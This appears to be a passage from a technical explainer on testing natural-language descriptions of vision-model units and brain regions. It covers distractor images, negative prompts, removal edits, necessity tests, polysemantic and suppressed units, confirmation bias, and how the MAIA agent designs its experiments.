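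Their significance tests, which compare a region's score for its own concept with its scores for unrelated concepts, show a similar gap. Of 260 pairs of a concept and a person, 173 passed with generated distractors and 47 with measured ones. Golbari and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the scanner dataset, which has few photographs of many concepts and distractors. BrainTRACE then recommends new images to show people in the scanner.

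There is also good evidence that the method works for broad categories. Of the 100 voxels with the highest specificity for each category, the share in areas that neuroscientists already associate with that category was 99 percent for bodies and words, 90 percent for faces and 74 percent for places.

The same image sets and scores can be used directly on vision models. The test is also simpler there, because a unit's activation can be computed exactly for any picture, without a separate model to predict it. Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.09 may come from prediction errors, which would not arise with a network unit. Another part may come from differences between generated pictures and photographs. Those differences would still affect a network unit, so it is worth adding some real photographs of open collars and scarves to the generated ones.

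We can't apply the 73 percent figure to methods that describe network units. MindSimulator had to assign a region to each of 260 concepts, whether or not the brain has one. Those methods start from a unit and search for words that fit it, so their rate of false descriptions could be quite different.

### Two meanings of "negative prompt"

When researchers test units, a negative prompt is a prompt for images that should not activate the unit. For example, "a man in a suit with an open collar" is a negative prompt for the necktie unit. Agents such as MAIA can write negative prompts themselves.

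In diffusion models, a negative prompt is text that the software steers the picture away from. A tester could enter "a man in a suit" as the ordinary prompt and "necktie" as the negative one. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, give the formula. At each step $t$, the network looks at the unfinished picture $x_t$ and predicts the noise in it, once for the ordinary prompt $p_+$ and once for the negative prompt $p_-$. The software combines the two predictions:

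$$\hat\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t,p_+)-w\,\epsilon(x_t,p_-).$$

It then removes some of the combined noise $\hat\epsilon$ and repeats the process. The guidance strength $w$ controls how strong the steering is. Without a negative prompt, $p_-$ is an empty text, and the formula makes the picture fit the ordinary prompt more closely. Rearranging it shows what a negative prompt changes:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,p_+)+w\big[\epsilon(x_t,p_+)-\epsilon(x_t,p_-)\big].$$

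The term in square brackets pushes the picture away from what the network would generate for "necktie" at that step. No step checks whether the picture contains a tie. According to Ban and colleagues, an object disappears when the two predictions cancel out, so the negative prompt must act on the right part of the picture before the object is finished.

A negative prompt can fail to remove an object because it takes effect too late. One study tested this in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 steps per picture. In one example, the word "glasses" in an ordinary prompt affected a woman's face within the first four steps, but as a negative prompt it affected the face only at the eighth. When removal failed, the object was nearly complete by the time the negative prompt took effect, and only fine details changed. A negative prompt can even add an object. Using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only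 the first three steps produced glasses in a picture that otherwise had none.

Ban and colleagues also measured how often negative prompts removed an object from a picture. The average success rate depended on which generation steps used the negative prompt. It was 54 or 63 percent when rated by GPT-4V, a vision-language model, and 65 or 80 percent when rated by people. At 80 percent, ten of fifty pictures of suits made with the negative prompt "tie" would show a tie.

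These measurements come from an old generator, and many newer ones don't offer negative prompts. *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* explains that the formula causes visible faults when applied directly to generators that produce a picture in one step. Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?* says that the model doesn't, and advises users to describe what they want to see, for example "empty street" instead of "no people". The company's newer model, FLUX 3 Image, has no negative prompt field either. For edits, however, the company recommends a direct instruction, such as "Remove the cat from the sofa".

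### Why "a man without a tie" may produce a tie

A tester might instead put the negation in the ordinary prompt. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, using pairs of prompts in which one asks for something and the other negates it, such as "a desk without a lamp". People examined pictures from two current generators, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, and still saw the negated thing in 87.3 percent of the pictures that should have lacked it. Some prompts negated properties or positions rather than objects, so the rate for neckties could differ.

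Training probably explains much of this. Captions usually name what a picture shows, so a generator's training data include many pictures of ties with the word "tie" in the caption and few captions that mention a missing tie. Putting "tie" in a prompt then makes a tie more likely, and "without" does little to counteract it. If the prompt describes a man in a suit, the suit also makes a tie more likely.

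On Gautam and colleagues' automatic score, FLUX.2 responded about twice as much to prompts that used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", as to prompts that used "no" or "not", although both effects were small. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored about 3.5 times as high on the same prompts as the average of three models with downloadable weights, but it, too, usually failed to remove the negated thing completely.

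A better prompt for the necktie test describes what should appear in place of the tie, for example "a man in a navy suit, top shirt button undone, bare neck visible". BrainTRACE's rule that distractor prompts must not mention the target has the same advantage, but a generator may still add something that usually appears in such a scene.

### Checking that the concept is absent

BrainTRACE's remaining failures show why the images need checking as well as the prompts. Many of the concepts that still failed were broad properties of an image, such as sky, reflection and lighting contrast. Golbari and colleagues looked at the distractors that most activated the corresponding regions and found that many contained the target, even though the prompts did not mention it and the vision-language model had passed the images. Outdoor scenes intended to lack sky had large areas of it, and scenes intended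 to lack reflections included water or glass.

A region that tracks sky would fail such a test. Some of BrainTRACE's apparent false positives may therefore be correct findings that were tested with faulty distractors.

A few bad distractors are enough to distort a score based on the hardest cases. Suppose a perfect necktie unit activates at 8 on every picture with a tie and at 1 on every other picture. With clean distractors, its distractor score is 7 and its AUC is 1. The table shows both scores when some "open collar" pictures actually contain ties.

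| Distractors without a tie | Distractors with a tie | Distractor score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 7.0 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 4 | 4.2 | 0.98 |
| 80 | 10 | 0 | 0.94 |

AUC is much less sensitive to these errors, but it is also less sensitive to real failures. If the same ten pictures had shown open collars that activated the unit at 8, neither score would have changed. So before interpreting either score, the tester has to inspect the distractors that activate the unit most, which takes a minute for ten pictures.

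The results of automatic checks depend on how the tester words the question. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of vision-language models with those of people on 600 generated images. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is perfect. Qwen3-VL-8B, which BrainTRACE uses, scored 69.7 on questions about whether something was present, such as "Is the bench wooden?", but 54.1 on negated questions, such as "Is the bench non-wooden?" Testers should therefore ask "Is there a necktie?" and keep the picture if the answer is no. BrainTRACE asks questions this way, so the wording does not explain its failures with sky.

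Besides lacking the target concept, a control image should contain the object it is meant to test. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that a generator can satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench, so they also require the bench to appear. Similarly, if an "open collar" prompt produces an empty street, the picture has no tie but doesn't test whether suits activate the unit. A second question should confirm that the suit is there. Golbari and colleagues check both conditions for retrieved photographs, but for generated distractors they describe only checking that the target is absent.

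### Distractors that are too easy

A test can also be so easy that people pass it without knowing what the unit tracks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a common test of how well people understand a unit. Participants see images that activate the unit strongly and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. The other new image is the distractor.

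In a control experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with images ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000 by the unit's activation. Participants could learn almost nothing from these images about what the unit tracks, so they should have been right half of the time. They were right in 60.0 percent of 2,480 trials for units of a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent of 1,840 trials for units of a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

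The participants could still use the weakly activating examples. If those show corn and one of the new images also shows corn, the other image is probably the answer. This works even for a participant who doesn't know what the unit responds to.

The effect was large enough to reverse a published comparison. In an earlier study with this task, people scored 83 percent on ResNet-50 and 80 percent on ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look easier to understand. Relative to the new baselines, however, they scored higher on ViT-B/32, by 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues then switched to tasks without distractors, such as clicking on the part of a new image where the unit is active.

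Tests with generated images have a similar weakness, because a vaguer description such as "office worker" can score nearly as well as "necktie" against random photographs. A tester can check this by generating pictures from the vaguer description and scoring them against the same controls. If "office worker" has an AUC of 0.93 and "necktie" has 0.95, most of the 0.95 is due to easy controls.

### Distractors that are too close

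At the other extreme, a distractor can be so similar to the concept that it arguably contains it. If bow ties activate the necktie unit, one tester may report a failure of specificity, while another may say that a bow tie is a kind of necktie and the unit responded correctly. The description "necktie" doesn't settle the question, so the tester has to decide before the test whether bow ties count as neckties.

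This difficulty arose in research on the face area that used Greebles, artificial objects that people can learn to tell apart. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* describes a dispute between researchers who think the area is specific to faces or face-like objects and researchers who think it responds to anything people have become expert at recognising. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition in the human visual system* reviews experiments in which the area also responded to artificial objects, cars and birds in people with the relevant expertise. It also cites later experiments which suggest that face-like parts of the test objects caused the response. If so, those objects were poor distractors for "face", and the response to them was no evidence for the expertise view. The dispute has continued because face-like parts are a harder explanation to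 apply to expertise with cars.

BrainTRACE uses robot hands as a distractor for "human hands", and its edits may replace a human face with an animal's. But Golbari and colleagues also found that animal faces activate known face areas. A region that tracks faces of any kind would therefore score badly for "human face", and the right response would be to shorten the description to "face".

For close distractors, the size of the response is more useful than a pass or a fail. Suppose a unit's average response is 8 to neckties, 6 to bow ties, 2 to scarves and 1 to open collars. The unit then seems to respond to knotted neckwear, most strongly to long ties. If the averages were instead 6 for open collars and 2 for bow ties, the leading hypothesis would be that the unit responds to shirt collars or suits. A single specificity score over all the distractors could be the same in both cases.

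## Testing necessity by removing the concept and looking for other triggers

If the generator works, every picture it draws for "necktie" contains a necktie, so 100 percent of the active ones do, whatever the unit tracks. Adding pictures without neckties doesn't solve this, because the percentage then depends on how many the tester makes. Suppose all 50 generated neckties activate the unit, and so do a fifth of the pictures of open collars. With 50 open collars, 50 of the 60 active pictures contain a necktie, or 83 percent. With 500, 50 of 150 do, or 33 percent. Neither figure estimates how often a necktie is present when the unit is active on ordinary photographs. Pictures of only neckties and open collars also can't show whether the unit responds to something else, such as cupcakes.

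A concept is necessary if the unit activates strongly only when the concept is present. Testing this requires different images from those used to test sufficiency. For a unit thought to track neckties, a tester can remove the necktie from a photograph that activates the unit and see whether the activation falls. The tester can also collect images that activate the unit and count how many contain a necktie.

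### Removing the concept from a photograph

Zaigrajew and colleagues used removal to test some of the descriptions that LINE had produced for units in a ResNet50 trained on scene photographs. They instructed an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, to remove the described concept from photographs that strongly activated the unit. When the editor removed a volcano, the activation of the "volcano" unit fell almost to zero, and the same happened with a "steam train" unit. Removing or altering a barometer also lowered the activation of the "barometer" unit.

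These examples were selected, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate, and Zaigrajew and colleagues also show failures. For two other units, the editor left the concept in some of the photographs. For a third, it changed unrelated parts of the scene, and the activation rose in one photograph out of six. The editor also sometimes changed a picture's resolution, and when the researchers edited more images, this alone seemed to lower activations. They conclude that someone has to inspect the edited pictures.

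A fall in activation can come from the disturbance that any edit causes. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, measured this kind of disturbance while studying a different question. For each unit near the end of a classifier called VGG19, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a random patch into one corner. A patch 32 pixels wide lowered the average activation by 5 percent, a 48-pixel patch by 10 percent and a 64-pixel patch by 19 percent. A tester therefore needs a control edit of the same size, made elsewhere in the same photograph. The effect to report is

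$$\Delta=a(x_{\text{control}})-a(x_{\text{removed}}),$$

where $x_{\text{removed}}$ is the photograph without the concept and $x_{\text{control}}$ is the photograph with something else removed.

Suppose a portrait activates the necktie unit at 8, and removing the tie lowers the activation to 2. If removing an equally large badge from the man's jacket instead gives 7, the difference between the two edits is 5, and most of the drop depends on what changed at the tie. If removing the badge gives 3, the difference is only 1. Both edits should use the same editor and output resolution so that any artefacts affect them equally.

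The control edit does not rule out that the unit tracks something that often appears with the concept. An editor that removes a tie has to paint something in its place, and Hesse and colleagues point out that the new content may introduce other concepts. The editor may also open the collar, which will make a unit that tracks buttoned collars less active. It helps to ask for several different replacements, as BrainTRACE does. If the activation falls by about the same amount whether the editor paints a buttoned collar, an open collar or a scarf, the missing tie is the most likely cause.

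### When the activation does not fall

If the activation stays high, the description may be wrong, the editor may have left part of the tie, or the photograph may contain a second trigger. A unit that responds to a tie or a jacket lapel will stay active when either one remains, so the tester has to remove them separately and together. The invented activations below are for such a unit.

| Edit | Activation |
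|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Tie removed | 8 |
| Lapels removed | 8 |
| Tie and lapels removed | 0 |

A tester who ran only the second row would conclude that ties do not affect this unit. The results are this clear-cut only if one trigger is enough to produce the full response. With average pooling, a tie and a lapel in different parts of the image may each add to the activation, so removing one would lower it only partly.

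Removing the concept from a photograph also can't reveal triggers in other photographs. To find out that a unit responds to cupcakes as well as neckties, the tester has to start from the unit and look for what activates it.

### An "all and only" test for language models

Huang and colleagues built a test of this kind for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. An earlier project had used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 of these neurons. Huang and colleagues took each description to mean that the neuron activates on all text that fits the description and on no other text, and they tested these two conditions with separate sets of sentences.

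1. To test "all", GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. An error is a sentence that fails to activate the neuron.
2. To test "only", they searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fits the description. An error is a passage that activates the neuron but does not fit.

The set for "all" corresponds to generated concept images. The set for "only" can contain triggers that nobody suspected, because the neuron's activations determine its contents. Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 percent of them valid, and excluded the wrong or ambiguous ones.

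The test covered 300 neurons. On average, P(active | concept) was 0.64 and P(concept | active) was 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56, so about half of the text that activated a neuron didn't fit its description. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" didn't respond to one mention of Thursday but was active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions were still far from arbitrary, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero.

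These 300 neurons came from the 0.6 percent with the best scores in the earlier project. The score measured how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations from its description on ten text excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Among the neurons tested, the score's correlation with F1 was −0.1. All of them scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, but a high score did not guarantee an accurate description.

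Ten excerpts of this kind are likely to miss a second trigger. Suppose 1 photograph in 100 shows a cupcake that activates the necktie unit moderately. The five strongest images would all show neckties, and there would be a 95 percent chance that five random images included no cupcake. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted this design to SAE features of vision models, testing each description on five strongly activating images and five random ones.

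Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses its neurons as the descriptions suggest. For example, they gave the model the text "The year after 2023 is" but replaced a neuron's value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They ran such swaps on groups of neurons described as responding to numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had no more effect than random ones. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had much larger effects, so the tasks could detect neurons that matter. But Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour.

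Even an accurate description can fail this test. For example, a unit could respond only to neckties, but switching it off might make no difference because many other units carry the same information.

### Sampling across the range of a vision unit

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already started from the unit, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves with a particular orientation. They grouped images by how strongly the neuron activated, drew the same number at random from each group, and mixed them. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images.

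Taking the same number of images from each band matters because the neuron was active in only 11 percent of cases, and usually weakly, so a random sample would have contained almost no strong responses. Images that strongly activated the neuron reliably showed curves. Many that weakly activated it did not appear to contain any, although tracing the activation back to the previous layer revealed faint curves in some of them.

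To summarise the whole range in one number, Cammarata and colleagues weighted the images by how much they contribute to the neuron's total activation. For a set of activation ranges $r$, the share that belongs to the concept is

$$\frac{\sum_r n_r\,\bar a_r\,p_r}{\sum_r n_r\,\bar a_r},$$

where $n_r$ is the number of images in the range, $\bar a_r$ is their mean activation, and $p_r$ is the share of the sampled images that contain the concept. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that set the neuron off by accident. That is plausible for a neuron with so much other evidence behind it, but 45 percent is a lot to explain in this way.

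The next table shows the method applied to the necktie unit, with invented numbers for 50,000 photographs. The tester inspects 30 photographs from each of the three active ranges.

| Activation | Photographs | Mean activation | Share of sample with a necktie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 50 | 9 | 100% |
| 4 to 8 | 250 | 6 | 60% |
| 1 to 4 | 2,000 | 2 | 10% |
| Below 1 | 47,700 | 0 | not inspected |

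Someone who looked only at the strongest images would find a necktie in every one. The share with a necktie is 67 percent (200/300) among all photographs with activation above 4, and 17 percent (400/2,300) among all those above 1. Weighting the latter group by activation raises its share to 29 percent (1,750/5,950). The 17 percent is uncertain by about 10 points either way, almost entirely because only 30 labelled photographs represent the 2,000 in the lowest active range, so any further labelling should go there.

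The photographs without a tie, 12 of which fall in the middle range, are at least as useful as the percentages. If ten of those 12 show cupcakes, the unit has a second trigger. If they show open collars, it probably tracks shirts or suits. If they have nothing in common, the unit may be noisy at that level, and "necktie" may fairly describe only its activations above 8.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports a distinct change in what some CLIP neurons respond to between medium and strong activations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) therefore scores descriptions separately for each activation range. One of its measures is the share of the activated area that shows the concept, which is a version of P(concept | active) for parts of an image.

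The crowd-sourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues applies the same idea to vision units on a larger scale. It tested five description methods on 200 units, using 90 photographs from the whole collection for each description, and the methods' average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. The best method, here limited to one concept per unit, was the only one that fits its descriptions to the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains its lead, and suspect that methods based on the strongest images produce descriptions too specific to cover the weaker activations.

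Labelling active images also requires a description clear enough to apply. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 percent of GPT-4's descriptions. Nobody can say for certain whether olive oil counts under "pizza and related food items". With a description like "neckties and related clothing", P(concept | active) would depend on each labeller's guess about what counts as related.

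### Units with several triggers

A polysemantic unit can pass every test except the one that starts from the unit and searches for whatever activates it. Suppose a unit's activation is 8 on images of neckties or cupcakes and 0 on everything else, and that in a collection of 50,000 photographs, 100 contain neckties and 300 contain cupcakes.

| Test | "Necktie" | "Cupcake" | "Necktie or cupcake" |
|---|---|---|---|
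| P(active given concept) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AUC of generated images against the collection | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Activation after removing the concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P(concept given active) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each trigger is sufficient, but neither is necessary. Two testers who started with different hypotheses, one with "necktie" and the other with "cupcake", could each publish a near-perfect AUC and convincing removal edits.

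A unit's description can leave out a second trigger, as happened in one of LINE's searches. Among the starting concepts, pictures of a pool table gave the highest mean activation, 0.88, ahead of "dumbbell" at 0.72. The language model then proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the label, although it doesn't cover pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the search concentrated on the highest-scoring path and neglected other features that might also activate the unit.

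Looking for one phrase to cover both triggers did not help. "Flat surface" scored 0.11, and the final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66, below "pool table" and far below "weightlifting". A phrase halfway between two triggers can describe things that activate the unit less than either trigger does, so a list with "or" is usually safer. The unit may also have a single trigger that nobody has named, perhaps a kind of room where both pool tables and weights appear. Each score is based on only five generated pictures, too few to tell whether the unit has one trigger or two.

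Longer descriptions fit better. Oikarinen and colleagues described units of a ResNet-50 by weighted sums of class labels, in an automated comparison that used SigLIP to judge what each photograph shows. The average correlation was 0.18 with one label per unit and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 labels. Some of the extra labels may be near-synonyms rather than separate triggers, and each one gives the tester one more thing to check.

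The alternative is to test the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into features that each respond to something more uniform. If an SAE separates neckties from cupcakes, the label "necktie" may pass all four tests on one of its features even though it fails on the original neuron.

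### Units that respond to an absence

So far, removing a trigger has lowered the activation or left it unchanged. For some units, removing a concept raises it. Hesse and colleagues say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept in an image $x$ if

$$a([x,C=1])<a([x,C=0]),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and the rest of the image stays the same. This is a stronger condition than mere indifference. A necktie unit doesn't encode the absence of buses, because adding a bus to a picture makes no difference to it.

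A network can build such a unit from two parts. One is a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept. The other is a source of positive activation, such as another concept or a constant offset, without which there would be nothing to suppress. For example, a unit could take the output of a collar detector and subtract the output of a necktie detector:

$$a=\max(0,\;a_{\text{collar}}-a_{\text{tie}}).$$

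If the collar detector gives 8 and the tie detector gives 7, the activation is 8 on a collar without a tie, 1 on a collar with a tie, and 0 on a picture with neither.

Hesse and colleagues first hand-built a small network that works like a motion detector in the fruit fly. One of its outputs subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, so it responds to rightward motion only when leftward motion is absent. They then trained a second small network to sort images by whether they contain a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from red and blue pixels and a negative weight from green ones. Adding a green pixel to images from this class lowered the output's average value from 0.22 to −0.11. In both networks, the images that produced the highest values contained only features that raise the output, and the suppressing concept appeared only in the images with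 the lowest values.

For classifiers trained on ImageNet, the researchers looked for the patches that gave each unit its lowest activations. They pasted these patches, or others, into a corner of each of the 100 photographs that activated the unit most. The table gives average activations for 48-pixel patches, measured before the network sets negative values to zero.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
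|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches removed most of the activation, although they covered only about 5 percent of the picture. The drop differed significantly from the drop for random patches in all 512 units of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. Suppression is therefore very common in these layers. This does not show that most units are best described by the absence of a concept, because the definition counts any concept that lowers the activation at all, and Hesse and colleagues searched the whole validation set for the most suppressive patches.

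Many of these absences seem to help with fine distinctions. In ResNet-50, a unit important for recognising border collies responds to parts of border collies and is suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Suppression also affects the classifier's predictions. When Hesse and colleagues added suppressive patches without raising any unit's activation, the predicted class changed for 8.2 percent of photographs, compared with 3.5 percent for random patches.

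Some older descriptions contain "not", such as "water but not blue". They come from methods that check whether a unit's active regions rarely overlap with a concept in photographs, which could happen even if the concept doesn't suppress the unit. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of concepts that one such method had marked with "not", the activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches in the same units. A tester has to add a concept to an image to establish that it suppresses a unit.

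### A necktie test on a unit that neckties suppress

A test with generated images can give a badly misleading result for the collar-minus-tie unit. Suppose that 3 percent of the control photographs show a collar without a tie and the others show no collar. The generated neckties all come with collars, so each image gives an activation of 1. That is higher than the 0 from 97 percent of the controls, so "necktie" gets an AUC of 0.97 even though neckties suppress the unit. MAD is only 0.56, which is a reason to doubt the result. Removing the tie from one of the generated images reveals the suppression, because the activation rises from 1 to 8.

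If the tie detector gave 8 instead of 7, the unit's activation on the generated necktie images would be 0. With half credit for equal activations, the AUC would be 0.485, very close to the 0.5 expected for an unrelated concept. The tester would probably discard "necktie" without learning that it strongly affects the unit. Measuring the activation before the network replaces negative values with zero can help, and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that these negative values are often interpretable. A more direct check is to add a tie to photographs that already activate the unit.

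A method based on the images that activate this unit most strongly would probably describe it as "shirt collar". That description passes both tests of necessity, since every active photograph shows a collar and removing the collar brings the activation to zero. It fails the sufficiency test only if some of the test pictures show collars with ties. The description "shirt collar without a necktie" passes all the tests.

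Suppression can also distort a removal test on a unit that does track neckties. Suppose scarves suppress the unit, and the editor replaces a tie with a scarf. The activation falls partly because the tie is gone and partly because the scarf is there. To separate the two effects, the tester can add a scarf to the original portrait while leaving the tie visible. If the activation still falls, the scarf was a poor replacement, and a plain shirt front would more fairly measure how much the unit depends on the tie.

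## Confirmation bias when the description writes its own test

Whoever writes a description usually also chooses the images that test it, and the obvious choice is images that fit the description. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, studied this habit with a number puzzle. He told 29 people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, without telling them the rule was that each number is larger than the last. They proposed other triples, learned whether each one fitted, and announced the rule when they felt sure of it. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" both times, and announce the wrong rule. Only six people found the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never reached a conclusion.

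### What positive tests can refute

Psychologists disagree about whether such results reveal a bias, and *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* suggests other explanations. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha's analysis in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) applies directly to vision units. They call a test positive if it uses a case that fits the hypothesis, and negative if it uses a case that doesn't. What each kind of test can refute depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. The table shows this for a unit that responds to all cats and nothing else.

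| Description | Relation to the images that activate the unit | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | Covers only some of them | None | A ginger cat |
| Animal | Covers them all, and others | A dog | None |
| Black animal | Covers some of them, and others | A black dog | A ginger cat |
| Car | Covers none of them | Any car | Any cat |
| Cat | Covers exactly these | None | None |

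In Wason's puzzle, no positive test could have refuted the guess "goes up by two", because every triple that goes up by two also fits the actual rule, increasing order. The description "black cat" has the same problem, since a thousand generated images of black cats would all activate the unit.

Klayman and Ha nevertheless defend positive testing, because it is often the better choice for rare properties. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs fit a description, that 100 activate the unit, and that 60 do both. A random photograph that fits the description has a 40 percent chance of exposing the error (40/100). A random photograph that doesn't fit has a 0.4 percent chance (40/9,900). In general, let $p$ be the share of photographs that fit the description, and suppose an equal share activates the unit. If a share $d$ fits without activating the unit, an equal share activates it without fitting,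 and the chances of finding an error are

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{positive test})=\frac{d}{p},\qquad P(\text{error}\mid\text{negative test})=\frac{d}{1-p}.$$

The positive test is more likely to find an error whenever $p$ is below one half. Most descriptions of units fit far fewer than half of all images.

The defence assumes that the description covers about as many images as the unit responds to, and that the tester picks negative cases at random. The description "black cat" violates the first assumption. If 20 of the 100 cats are black, positive tests never find the error, and a random negative test finds it 0.8 percent of the time (80/9,980). A tester who deliberately tries cats of other colours finds it at once. This matters for vision units because descriptions based on the images that activate a unit most strongly are often too narrow, as Oikarinen and colleagues suspect. It makes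 sense to start with positive tests, which quickly eliminate bad descriptions, and then to try images just outside any description that survives.

A tester can favour a description by generating only images that should activate the unit if the description is right, by scoring the description with the same measure or image generator that selected it, or by letting someone who knows the hypothesis judge the images. Each of these faults can occur without the others.

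### How MAIA designs its own experiments

An agent is a language model that can take actions through software tools. Rott Shaham and colleagues built MAIA as an agent that guesses what a unit responds to and then designs experiments to check. It runs on GPT-4V, a model that reads text and images, and it writes short Python programs that use six kinds of tool:

- a function that returns the unit's activation on any image and highlights the most active region
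- a search for the unit's top 15 photographs
- an image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5
- an image editor, InstructPix2Pix
- a second copy of GPT-4V that describes images, or summarises what several have in common, without knowing MAIA's hypotheses
- a log of results for later experiments.

MAIA often starts with the top photographs. Its instructions tell it to list several hypotheses, write an experiment that tests all of them, wait for the activations, revise the list and repeat. When it is confident, it returns a description and a short label.

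Some of these instructions should reduce confirmation bias. MAIA is told to try both general and specific concepts, to remember that a unit may respond to several unrelated things, and to write summaries that earlier hypotheses have not influenced. But it is also told to update its hypotheses only if activations are higher than in previous experiments, which has the opposite effect. Suppose black cats gave an activation of 8 and a ginger cat also gives 8. The second result refutes the hypothesis "black cat", but because 8 is no higher than before, an agent that followed this instruction literally would keep the hypothesis.

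Rott Shaham and colleagues report a similar failure. In one run, MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated the unit more than the top photographs did. It then stopped and gave a description specific to that one image, without testing anything more general. They conclude that MAIA still needs a person to guard against confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from small samples.

Newer agents are still designed to use small samples. The compact instructions for the MAIA-style agent in *AnyBottle* recommend experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time. If a unit responds to half of all open collars, a single picture of one will fail to activate it half the time, and the agent may then conclude that open collars don't matter. Further small experiments can correct this error, but only if the agent tests open collars again.

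### Checking MAIA's descriptions

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial units to compare MAIA's descriptions with known answers. A detection program looks for a named concept in the image, and its confidence serves as the activation. Some units respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present. One unit responds to a suit only if there is also a tie, so a tester who never generated a suit without a tie would probably miss the condition.

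Paid raters compared pairs of descriptions with the true function. They preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, a captioning method, 73 percent of the time, and to a human expert's description 53 percent of the time. The test covers only concepts that the detector can find, so it leaves out units that respond to edges or abstract shapes.

For ordinary units, Rott Shaham and colleagues turned the descriptions into predictions:

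1. For each label, a copy of GPT-4 writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated, neutral images, such as "a red bus".
2. The prompts for the labels from MAIA, MILAN and human experts go into one pool of 42.
3. For each label, another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts that fit best and the seven that fit worst.
4. DALL-E 3 draws the pictures, and the testers compare the unit's average activation on the two sets.

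Pooling prompts across methods means that each label is also tested on images its own method didn't propose. If a unit responds to both trains and dogs but one method labels it only "trains", the neutral images for that label may include dogs from another method's prompt. The high activation on those images then counts against "trains".

Pooling probably helps less with things that usually accompany the concept. Suppose one label is "necktie" and another is "man in a suit". A prompt for a suit with an open collar fits "necktie" better than a prompt for a red bus does, so it is unlikely to be among the seven worst fits. It would probably be among the 28 prompts that don't count toward the score for "necktie".

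The table gives the average activation on activating and then on neutral images for 100 units from each of two models.

| Vision model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.37 / 1.14 | 3.50 / 1.33 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.36 / 1.55 | 3.41 / 1.75 |

MAIA's activating images produced the highest activations in both models, but the gap between activating and neutral images was slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect, which matches words to photographs and runs no experiments. MAIA had a clear lead in a third model, DINO, where its activating images produced an average activation of 1.93, compared with 1.03 for MILAN and 0.44 for CLIP-Dissect.

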